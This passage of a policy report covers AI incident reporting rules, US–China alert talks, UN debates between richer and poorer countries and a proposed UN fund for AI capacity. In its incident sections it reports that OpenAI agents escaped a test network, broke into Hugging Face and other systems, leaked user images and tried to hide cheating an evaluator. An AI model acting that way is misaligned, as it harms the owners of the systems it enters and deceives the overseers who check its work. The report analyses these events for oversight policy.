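- An **AI incident** is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.
- A **serious AI incident** involves a death or a grave form of one of those harms. Disruption of critical infrastructure must also be irreversible.
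- An **AI hazard** is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist notices in time.

The definition includes both direct and indirect harm, so it covers the Dutch childcare scandal, even though officials made the final decisions. The word "plausibly" is harder to apply. Depending on how cautious officials are, they could classify almost all odd behaviour by a frontier model as a hazard, or almost none of it.

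In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a list of 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was, which industry it occurred in and what the AI system was doing. If Kenya and Japan both used the list, an analyst could compare their cases. The framework is voluntary, and it does not specify where a hospital or company should send the completed form.

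### What news reports miss

The OECD gathers cases from the press because it lacks a steady supply of official reports. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which launched in November 2023, uses a commercial service that collects news articles from around the world. Software picks out articles that seem to describe harm from AI and groups those about the same event. A language model then sorts the events by type, severity and the people affected. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor captures only a subset of AI incidents and hazards.

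Recorded incidents may be a very small subset of those that occur. The AI Incident Database, a separate collection that volunteers and editors build largely from news reports, had 233 incidents for 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The UN panel estimates that about 1.2 million children in 11 countries have been victims of sexual deepfakes. The two figures measure different things, since one entry can cover many victims. But even if all 233 entries had been about those children, each would have had to cover more than 5,000 of them on average.

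The gap is wider for incidents reported in languages other than English. At its launch, the OECD monitor processed about 150,000 articles a day, all in English, which fewer than one in five people speak. This affects lower-income countries unevenly. Kenya, India and Nigeria have large English-language newspapers, so an incident in Nairobi has a fair chance of being included. An incident in Senegal or Mozambique would probably be included only if a foreign correspondent covered it. Official channels don't fill the gap either. Qiao and colleagues found few countries with stable reporting arrangements.

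Incident counts based on news also miss incidents that nobody has disclosed to journalists. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Australia's prime minister disclosed the intrusion on 23 September, so a news-based count would have missed this incident involving a frontier model for about three months. Such counts are still useful for finding examples, but they are a poor guide to trends because a rise can mean only that more reporters are covering AI.

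### Who has to report by law

Voluntary reports can include near misses, which are often the most instructive cases, but companies can leave out anything embarrassing. Laws make reporting mandatory, but for a much shorter list of events. The EU's AI Act sets one reporting duty for suppliers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and another for developers of models that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models.

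| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The supplier | The developer | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | A serious incident, with much the same harms | Death or injury after theft of model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
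| To whom | The national authority where it happened | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Position in December 2026 | Little effect until December 2027 | Applies, with fines possible since August 2026 | Applies since January 2026 |

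California sets a high bar for reporting AI incidents. A loss of control must be reported only if it kills or injures someone. Deception must be reported even if no one is hurt, but only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from a single event. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like OpenAI.

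The European list includes breaches of fundamental rights, so it covers many more everyday harms. A benefits system that unlawfully discriminated by citizenship could require a report even if nobody was physically hurt. But suppliers of high-risk systems report to the authority in the EU country where the incident happened. If one of these systems caused a death in Lagos, the Act would not require its supplier to tell anyone in Nigeria.

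Neither law provides for automatic sharing of incident reports with the rest of the world. A warning sent to regulators in Brussels or Sacramento therefore may not reach the many other countries where the same model is in use.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began work on their own alert system in September 2026. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and afterwards announced that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent argued that the two leading AI powers should be more transparent with each other because incidents can cross borders. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes the contacts before the summit as the countries' first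 AI dialogue, although their officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping approved an incident channel and a regular dialogue during Xi's state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. Each government published its own text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American text announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, a channel for "SI incidents" and another exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue", a channel for "AI incidents" and an exchange "in November 2026".

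"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text does not. The difference could be harmless, but it could also cause an argument. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and that definition would exclude a rogue agent of 2026.

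EconoTimes points out that the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel, what makes an incident reportable or what either side should do after an alert. An agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1971 was much clearer about what to report. It required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained event that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

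On 10 November Bessent said the American side expected to use the talks to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, keep human judgment in command and set up a direct line for prompt alerts, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary did not list these subjects. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had emphasised preventing the misuse and abuse of AI, as The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports. The two sides' aims overlap, but a government concerned mainly with misuse may not consider a developer's failed test reportable.

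There is no clear public evidence that the exchange due in November took place. By 17 November neither government had announced a date. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump told NBC that both favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 20 November that the leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI. But the presidents met for only an hour and also had trade on the agenda, so their talk was a poor substitute for a meeting of officials who could settle what to report. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal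 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

A working channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose that AI agents under test in California entered a Chinese hospital's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers. Christopher LaRoche, as summarised by EconoTimes, warns that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Washington could use the channel to explain that the test had gone wrong, but a government behind a real attack would offer the same excuse. Chinese officials would find the explanation easier to believe if it came with records and they already knew the people giving it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, therefore want the two capitals to get used to talking before a crisis.

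The US government would also have to know about the failed test, but no general federal law requires an American developer to report one. China has required network operators since November 2025 to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so the Chinese government may learn of a comparable accident at a Chinese company sooner, whether or not it then contacts the US government.

### The agents at Hugging Face

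The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of all these arrangements, because the harm was real and both companies have described it. The agents escaped from a restricted test network, and their attack lasted five days.

Each company had part of the evidence. Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did in its systems, and OpenAI knew which model was running and what task it had. The UN panel's brief combined their accounts with METR's and came out on 21 September, seven to 12 weeks after the event. More details emerged four days later, when Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The next day, Fortune carried an Associated Press report on the new US–China channel, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

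| Arrangement | Would it have required a report? |
|---|---|
| OECD framework | No. The intrusion fits the definition of an incident, but reporting is voluntary |
| EU duty for high-risk systems | No. Testing agents is not a listed use, and the rules for such uses had not started |
| EU duty for models with systemic risk | Possibly, if the EU's rules covered the model and the harm was serious enough |
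| California's SB 53 | Probably not. Nobody is known to have been injured |
| US–China channel | No. It did not exist, and it still has no agreed threshold |

Reporting requirements are least certain in the European Union. Under the voluntary code that accompanies the AI Act, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. But the Act mainly governs models already on the EU market, so lawyers could dispute whether it covers one still being tested. The Commission also could not fine such developers until 2 August, after the intrusion.

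In California, the argument would be about deception, because the agents' attempt to hide that they had cheated an evaluator comes close to one of the state's reporting triggers. OpenAI could answer that this did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The model's size also matters, which was Sam McCandlish's objection to the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Older data protection law might have been stricter. If the leaked images included personal data of people in the EU, the company would normally have 72 hours to notify a regulator, unless the leak was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The notification would describe the leaked data, but it would not need to explain why an AI system ignored its limits.

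### One shared mechanism

Speakers at the Security Council called for countries to share incident reports, as did the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. Nuclear power provides a precedent. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radioactive contamination before the Soviet Union had announced the accident at Chernobyl. Within five months, governments had negotiated a convention that obliges states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. Countries depend even more on being notified of incidents involving AI agents, which leave no radiation for them to measure.

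A similar arrangement for AI could use the OECD's criteria as its reporting form. A company would report once, to one national authority, which would immediately warn affected countries and add an anonymous version to a common pool. Such a pool could have helped in 2026, when OpenAI's agents were involved in intrusions at RubyGems in May, the Australian statistics service in June and Hugging Face in July. Each victim saw only one break-in, but an office with all the reports would have seen a pattern. A reporting duty would have allowed that office to warn others before July only if OpenAI had already detected the earlier intrusions.

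Companies and governments both have reasons for secrecy. Criminals can use a detailed report on an unrepaired weakness, and competitors can learn what a new model can do from a report on its behaviour. No government will volunteer an account of its own intelligence service's agents. The nuclear convention deals with a similar problem by making notification of weapons accidents voluntary. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, according to EconoTimes, that the United States and China could begin by sharing non-sensitive technical information. California keeps its incident reports out of public records and will publish anonymous summaries from 2027. This protects secrets but prevents outsiders from checking whether the state acted on a warning.

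Liability is a harder problem, because a company's lawyers will discourage it from writing down facts that a victim could use in court. American aviation encourages candour by having pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the aviation regulator. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, and the scheme receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. But protecting a pilot who admits to a near miss is different from protecting a company whose agents have broken into a stranger's computers, because a victim such as Hugging Face would need the facts to claim damages. Regulators could reasonably protect reports of near misses while giving victims of actual harm full access to the evidence.

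For nine days, Grok produced an average of more than two sexualised images of women a second. No office could have handled a report on each image, but one report on the product would have been enough. Regulators could ask for immediate notice of serious incidents and periodic totals of the rest, which would also show any rise in small failures. Countries without an incident response team would need help receiving reports. Several of them could share a regional duty desk, with staff who read urgent alerts at night and know whom to call in each ministry.

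## What richer and poorer countries ask for

A regional duty desk needs equipment, trained staff and money to pay them. Governments disagree about whether this kind of help should come before limits on frontier AI. Much of what they asked for in 2026 fits the usual explanation that rich countries care about frontier safety while poorer ones care about access and present harms, but that explanation is wrong about several important countries, including the United States.

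### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a good place to test the claim because countries at every level of income spoke there. More than 3,000 people came to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly had listed seven subjects for the Dialogue, and the United Nations grouped them into four themes:

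- the opportunities and wider effects of AI, from economic to linguistic
- AI divides, capacity-building and open models
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and how different countries' rules can work together
- human rights, transparency and human oversight

The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the event. Ministers read short prepared statements. The chairs ran out of time on the second afternoon and apologised to the delegations that had not yet spoken, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

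The two ambassadors wrote a non-binding summary of what they had heard; governments did not negotiate a declaration. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the ambassadors saw "emerging convergence". First, AI could do a lot for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access to the technology. Second, gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist and need sustained investment. Third, human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life. Fourth, no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

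None of these points is about testing or controlling frontier models, even though safety was one of the four themes. Several governments raised the subject but disagreed about what to do, so the chairs had less agreement to report.

### What 1,500 submissions show

The organisers asked for written views beforehand and received more than 1,500 submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

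The published ranking does not show whether richer and poorer countries answered differently, because it compares governments with companies, universities and campaign groups and does not separate governments by income. It seems to support the usual explanation because about two-thirds of UN members are lower-income countries.

Many of the answers that put safety first probably came from lower-income countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Region is only a rough guide to income, since Asia includes Japan and Singapore, but these figures suggest that concern about safety is not limited to rich countries.

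The form also limits what the ranking can show. The OECD's completed copy shows that respondents could select up to four of seven themes, so they did not have to choose between capacity and safety. If 90 out of 100 governments selected capacity-building and 85 selected safety, capacity-building would rank first even though at least 75 governments had selected both. The safety option, "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", was also broad. A government that selected it could have been worried about a frontier model that nobody can shut down or a health chatbot that gives the wrong dose.

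Some submissions are the opposite of what the usual explanation predicts. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed definitions of "AI red lines". The Global Digital Justice Forum, another civil society coalition, said it chose safety because of the International AI Safety Report's evidence of growing harm. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association in Washington, wanted companies to take part "on equal footing with governments" and hoped the Dialogue would complement existing work.

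Part of the disagreement is between governments and campaigners in the same countries. Ministers have to improve clinics and create jobs, and will be blamed if neighbouring countries get ahead. Campaigners watch for abuse, including by their own governments.

### Two resolutions with much in common

The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China. The Chinese-led resolution was mainly about development, while the American-led one addressed both safety and development.

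| | Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Support | No vote; more than 120 other states backed it | No vote; more than 140 co-sponsors |
| First promise | Bridge AI and other digital divides | Bridge AI and other digital divides |
| Safety | Testing before release, reports of incidents and misuse, labels for AI-made content | General support for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI |
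| Human rights | Stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law | General duty of respect; measures against bias |
| Help for developing countries | Funding, skills, technology transfer on agreed terms | Much the same, in more detail, and a UN report on the obstacles |
| Business | Support for innovation and investment | "Non-discriminatory business environment" |

The American text, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), contains far more detail on safety. Under it, for example, states should encourage testing before deployment and let users and outsiders report problems afterwards. But it also has a long paragraph on aid, calling for "urgently mobilizing" finance and technical assistance. Nearly half of the 55 states that first sponsored the draft were lower-income countries at the time,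 including Kenya, Liberia and Zambia.

Almost every request in the Chinese text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), concerns capacity. China can quote its phrase "non-discriminatory business environment" against American limits on chip exports. The phrase names no country, so the United States could accept it. Both resolutions leave out military AI.

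*General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024) reports more than 120 supporters for the American resolution, and *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (Xinhua, 2024) reports more than 140 for the Chinese one. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 states must have put their names to both.

This overlap is limited evidence of agreement, because co-sponsoring a non-binding resolution commits a government to almost nothing and can please two powerful partners in the same year. But it does show that few governments in 2024 thought they had to choose between safety and development. The biggest change since then has been in US policy. The United States led a UN resolution on AI safety, then two years later voted against the membership of the UN's scientific panel.

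### Five speeches from September 2026

Governments had more reason to choose by September 2026, after break-ins by AI agents that summer. Jahangir and Hendrix collected statements from countries other than China and the Western AI powers, and five of them are hard to place in a single camp.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". A government could demand a say in the rules whichever AI risk it feared most. The World Bank classifies Barbados as a high-income country, so its weak bargaining position comes from its small size.

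**Nigeria.** In a statement delivered for President Bola Tinubu, Vice-President Kashim Shettima refused to surrender to "paranoia". He acknowledged that people could use AI to wage war, but put more weight on health care, education and farming.

**Pakistan.** Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country takes calls for pacing seriously. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the capabilities of frontier AI grow. But Dar said pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", in which a few countries or companies control access to the technology.

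India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models. India wants to build AI as well as use it, so a limit on new models might one day apply to Indian companies.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued against regulating AI before harm occurs, and promised tax incentives and limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, instead wants a company to pay if its agent hacks a bank in her country. Argentina asks for less protection than Barbados, although its income per person is lower.

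Other lower-income countries had different priorities. Türkiye wanted a UN convention on AI, while Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked AI to their minerals, which give them something to bargain with because electronics makers need cobalt and other metals from the region.

These are single sentences from long speeches, and leaders at the General Assembly speak partly to voters at home. Still, Pakistan chose to support pacing with a condition, when a government that wanted no limits on frontier AI could have left pacing out of its speech.

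### High-income countries disagree too

The United States has the most frontier developers and is among the countries most opposed to international rules on them. In Geneva, the White House adviser Katie Strickland spoke mainly about getting more people to use AI. She called voluntary cooperation with industry "the only AI security approach agile enough" to deal with new problems, on the grounds that companies, unlike governments, know where the technology is heading.

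Germany's digital minister told the same meeting that safety "cannot be added at the end" and announced a national institute to evaluate advanced systems. The European Commission's representative said EU law intervenes only when a risk is too high, and promised more public supercomputers and an "AI-first approach". Bahrain is leading preparatory work on a study for a global AI treaty. Chile, also a high-income country, wanted governance "not born out of fear", a view similar to the one in Nigeria's speech.

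Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, but its minister in Geneva talked mostly about development. She described support for AI tools in more than 40 African languages and for 13 AI laboratories. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a single set of global principles and standards.

The table groups these positions by what governments asked for. Every row has countries from both income groups.

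| Position in 2026 | High-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger international control of frontier AI | Finland, Norway, Germany | Kenya, South Africa |
| A treaty or convention | Bahrain (preparing a study) | Türkiye |
| Little regulation in advance | United States | Argentina |
| More national control over AI | European Union, through its own computing | India, Mali |
| Wider access for poorer countries | South Korea, Britain | Malawi, Pakistan, Zimbabwe |
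| Protection of children | European Union | Indonesia, Iraq |

The European Union is in the last row because its representative warned in Geneva that people can use AI to manipulate and exploit children.

A country's income predicts whether its government asks for help much better than it predicts whether that government fears frontier AI. In Geneva, lower-income governments repeatedly asked for money, computing power or training. High-income governments offered or praised such help but did not ask for it.

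### Why so many governments put capacity first

The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, calls AI "first and foremost a development issue" in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It warns that its members could become dependent on AI systems from abroad, including some that foreign companies trained on those countries' own data.

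A health ministry that runs its services on a foreign model also has to consider that the supplier's government could interfere. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the summit briefing with Tanner and colleagues, argued in July 2026 that the Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's own hopes of exporting American AI.

Infrastructure is a more basic problem. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, said that 5G networks covered 70% of people in the Asia-Pacific region in 2025 but only 12% in Africa. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's population but attracted only 3% of data-centre investment in 2024. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the Dialogue that 27% of working-age people in the global North use AI, compared with 15% in the global South. He expected that ratio, 1.8 to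 one, to pass two to one within a year.

Many governments also lack regulators. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to Bogantes Zamora, and Chad's minister said his country has no general framework for AI. Malawi's minister said this leaves countries with an "impossible choice" to "accept unacceptable risks or be left behind". Malawi has to meet the same standards as much richer countries without the staff or electricity to do so. Indonesia's minister made the same point, calling for "capacity before compliance".

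Even a large company struggles with the variety of rules. Syed Ahmed of Infosys told the Dialogue that his firm had tried to use AI to match requirements across standards and laws, and found it much harder than expected. For example, "transparency" in an ISO standard meant that a model should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. A small ministry that copies both texts may not notice that they use the word differently.

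Okolo and Raji (2026) describe these problems as a cycle of dependency and exclusion. Countries with weak education and digital infrastructure have little say in decisions about AI, so the resulting rules reflect the priorities of Western governments and companies. Those rules then do little to help the excluded countries catch up. Okolo and Raji see national and regional AI strategies as a possible way to break the cycle.

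The same governments also have reason to care about safety because they are exposed to misuse. Namibia's minister was worried about AI-assisted violence against women. Mali's called AI a "systemic risk" as well as a historic opportunity, and warned that unrepresentative data can make discrimination worse. Safeguards also tend to be weaker in languages such as Kiswahili. Calls for "capacity before compliance" still seem to leave room for some regulation now. Indonesia, for example, has gone further than many rich countries on child protection by requiring children to wait until they are 16 to have accounts on high-risk platforms. Its minister said that platforms had reportedly deactivated five million accounts in five months.

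### The case for access first

A country that waits for AI to become safe also misses out on its benefits, a loss that is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in incident reports. Britain's minister described a maternal health service in Kenya that uses AI and has reached millions of mothers, helping more women with high-risk pregnancies to see a specialist. If a similar service could work in Malawi, each year of delay would leave some women there without that help.

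Lower-income governments can also argue that they need capacity before they can test AI systems or respond to break-ins. They have good reason to object if rich countries expect them to give up cheap technology to reduce frontier risks that American and Chinese companies are producing.

Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, question the assumption that more access to AI is always good. They think this assumption diverts attention from who profits when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads, and from whether AI projects help development at all. This is a serious objection to buying AI for its own sake, but it is less convincing against a maternal health service that works, so governments need to evaluate projects one by one.

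The five civil society coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative's report add that developing countries already suffer disproportionately from the mining, heavy energy use and exploitative work that AI relies on, while most of the economic benefit goes elsewhere. The coalitions also want bans on AI systems that meaningfully increase the threat of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so they evidently see frontier risk as a concern for poorer countries as well as rich ones.

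### The case for frontier safety first

The best argument for putting frontier safety first applies to poorer countries too. An engineered pathogen or a cyberattack can harm people who have no access to AI, and those in countries with few hospital beds and no incident response team would probably suffer most. On this view, Malawi has more reason than Germany to want strict testing of AI models developed in California.

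Governments that can act on only one problem at a meeting should arguably choose the one they cannot fix later. Nobody can undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model, whereas training regulators and connecting villages takes many years and is still useful if it starts late.

This argument supports limits on a small number of developers, but it does not justify spending less on clinics or language data. The government of the country where a frontier company is based does most of the work of restraining it. The United States could require independent tests without taking any money from Malawi. Diplomats' limited time is a more realistic constraint than money.

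### When does pacing become gatekeeping?

Pakistan's warning is the most useful link between the two sides because it concerns how to design limits, not whether to have them. Policies described as "pacing" can have opposite effects on poorer countries.

Rules on advanced AI could narrow or widen the gap between the leading developers and those behind them, depending on their design. If governments agreed not to let anyone train a model more capable than today's best, the leading American and Chinese companies would have to stop, while an Indian developer two years behind could catch up. If governments instead required a licence for every advanced model, with security measures that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, the leaders could afford to continue but the Indian developer could not.

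Pakistan may have in mind an obvious precedent, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons, and the other members gave up the option in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament. All five still have their weapons more than half a century later. Pakistan and India never joined the treaty.

People would lose more in their ordinary lives by being excluded from AI than from nuclear weapons, because frontier models are useful to almost everyone and nuclear weapons have little civilian use. But unlike the nuclear treaty, a limit on AI could bind the leading countries first. Countries that fear gatekeeping could reasonably support a limit only if it did so.

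Open-weight models are the hardest case. Pakistan's technology minister asked in Geneva for access to open-source models, and Namibia's wanted "responsible" open-source AI, because a country can run such models on its own machines and no foreign supplier can switch them off. But this also means that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is released. A ban on releasing the weights of models that could help make a pathogen would be gatekeeping, but it would still be justified if the tests used to identify those models were sound. Governments would have a much weaker case for banning open models that only compete with American products.

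Independent testers could help separate the two cases, especially if some of them came from countries that want access. Without independent testing, Pakistan would have to rely on the leading developers' claims about which models are too dangerous to share.

### What happened to the 118 absent countries

At the Dialogue, Bogantes Zamora supported the demand for a say in the rules with the count of 118 absent countries, which UN Trade and Development had published in its Technology and Innovation Report of April 2025. The figure goes back to September 2024, when an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General compared seven initiatives from outside the UN:

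- the OECD's AI Principles of 2019
- the G20's AI Principles of 2019
- a 2022 ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI
- the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI treaty
- a G7 ministers' statement of 2023
- the Bletchley Declaration of 2023
- the Seoul ministers' statement of 2024

The advisory body counted the states that were party to each. Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, and 118 states were party to none.

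The method is simple and easy to repeat, but it measures only formal membership, not influence. It counts a country as included even if that country signed one declaration without changing a word. The advisory body also left out UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, which all UNESCO member states adopted, because it is a UN text. Including it would have left very few countries absent. The figure is therefore good evidence that small groups wrote most of the early texts, but it does not reliably show that 118 governments had never discussed AI.

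Attendance has improved a great deal since then. Eighty-six countries signed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, and 163 sent delegations to the Dialogue in Geneva. Only about 30 UN members could have missed the Dialogue, so at least 88 of the 118 probably attended. Small countries also had leading roles. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the Dialogue, and Costa Rica's minister co-chaired the session on safety with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI.

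In the Global Network Initiative's report, civil society coalitions asked the organisers to help people from the global South get visas for the next session, which suggests that some could not be sure of attending. Aneja and Gupta want regular regional meetings with the money and authority to set priorities, instead of one-off consultations that feed into a central event.

The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations lists the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as chairs. Before then, Costa Rica wants governments to make progress on shared terms, comparable risk classes, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. Each country could introduce these at its own speed. Both a ministry with three AI staff and an institute that tests frontier models could use all five.

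## Sharing computing power, models and money

Testing AI in many languages takes machines, data and trained people. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants a chatbot for pregnant women in Chichewa, the country's most widely spoken language. The ministry needs computing power to run the model, text and recordings in Chichewa to adapt it, engineers to do the work, and midwives to check the answers. To oversee the chatbot as well as use it, the ministry also needs an institution that can take it offline if it recommends a dangerous dose.

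Training is the easiest of these for outsiders to supply. The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), by Secretary-General António Guterres, describes several schemes. The ITU runs an AI Skills Coalition with 50 partners, and Germany's development agency teaches officials to write rules for buying and assessing AI. According to the report, over 87% of the German course's graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. That figure is hard to take literally because no official implements a national strategy alone, and without a comparison group it doesn't show how much the course contributed. Chips and good local data cost more, and the UN has proposed a fund to help pay for them.

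### The proposed Global Fund for AI

Guterres wrote the report because governments had asked, in the Global Digital Compact, for financing options. He sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, hardly any AI specialists and usually no AI strategy, while tier 4 countries build large models themselves. In 2024, 59% of UN members and 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

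The fund would concentrate on tier 0 countries, where private investors expect too little return for the risk. Guterres wants each of these countries to have a minimum of computing power, data, skills and ready-made models, with a strategy and a national AI centre to manage them. He estimates that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries to tier 1 in two to four years. A tier 1 country has a basic computing facility, perhaps at a university, and a few trials in fields such as health or farming.

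The UN counts 92 vulnerable states, which are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. If they shared the fund equally, each would get between $11 million and $33 million. Assuming a price of $40,000 each, $10 million would buy 250 advanced chips. That is plenty for adapting an existing model to Chichewa, since Sunbird AI ran its Ugandan speech recognition study on about 20 hours of chip time. But 250 chips would take more than three years to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so the fund would not create new frontier developers.

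A steering committee of donors, UN agencies, representatives of the receiving countries and others would guide the fund. Independent experts would assess projects, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. Guterres wants contributions and decisions to be public, and suggests the fund could close once it has met its goals. He does not specify how many committee seats the receiving countries would have. If they had few, donors could direct the money toward their own suppliers.

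One of Guterres's precedents is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. Its board includes governments that receive grants, and it releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Targets discourage waste, but a country with frequent power cuts is more likely to miss one and lose the next payment. Guterres therefore also recommends ordinary grants for tier 0, which would let countries plan further ahead.

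Governments and foundations would supply most of the money. Because public budgets are tight, Guterres adds some less familiar sources:

- **Donations from technology platforms.** A group of large platforms could give 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, they would need $2 trillion in transactions to raise $1 billion.
- **Bonds.** Donors would make binding pledges over many years, and investors would provide the money at once by buying bonds that the pledges repay. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, nearly doubled its funding in the scheme's first five years this way.
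- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI.

Guterres compares the platform donations to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. Although France and several other countries made that charge compulsory, it raised only about $130 million a year on average. At that rate, a $3 billion fund would take more than 20 years to fill.

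Bonds also suit vaccines better than chips, because donors who signed 20-year pledges in 2027 would still be paying in the 2040s for processors that were obsolete by the early 2030s, though buildings and power lines would last. Debt swaps only help if the country would otherwise have repaid the debt. If it could not have, the swap replaces a debt it would mostly not have repaid with spending it has to fund.

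In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his range, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July he said he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reports. Neither statement was a pledge from donors. A year after his report, governments were still waiting for his recommendations. The UN's progress tracker, *Objective 5.9*, nevertheless marks a milestone on AI financing as "completed", because the milestone was to submit a report.

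### The fund compared with company spending

Guterres argued in New Delhi that the $3 billion fund would be less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to invest up to roughly $740 billion in 2026. The fund would equal 0.4% of that total, or about a day and a half of spending.

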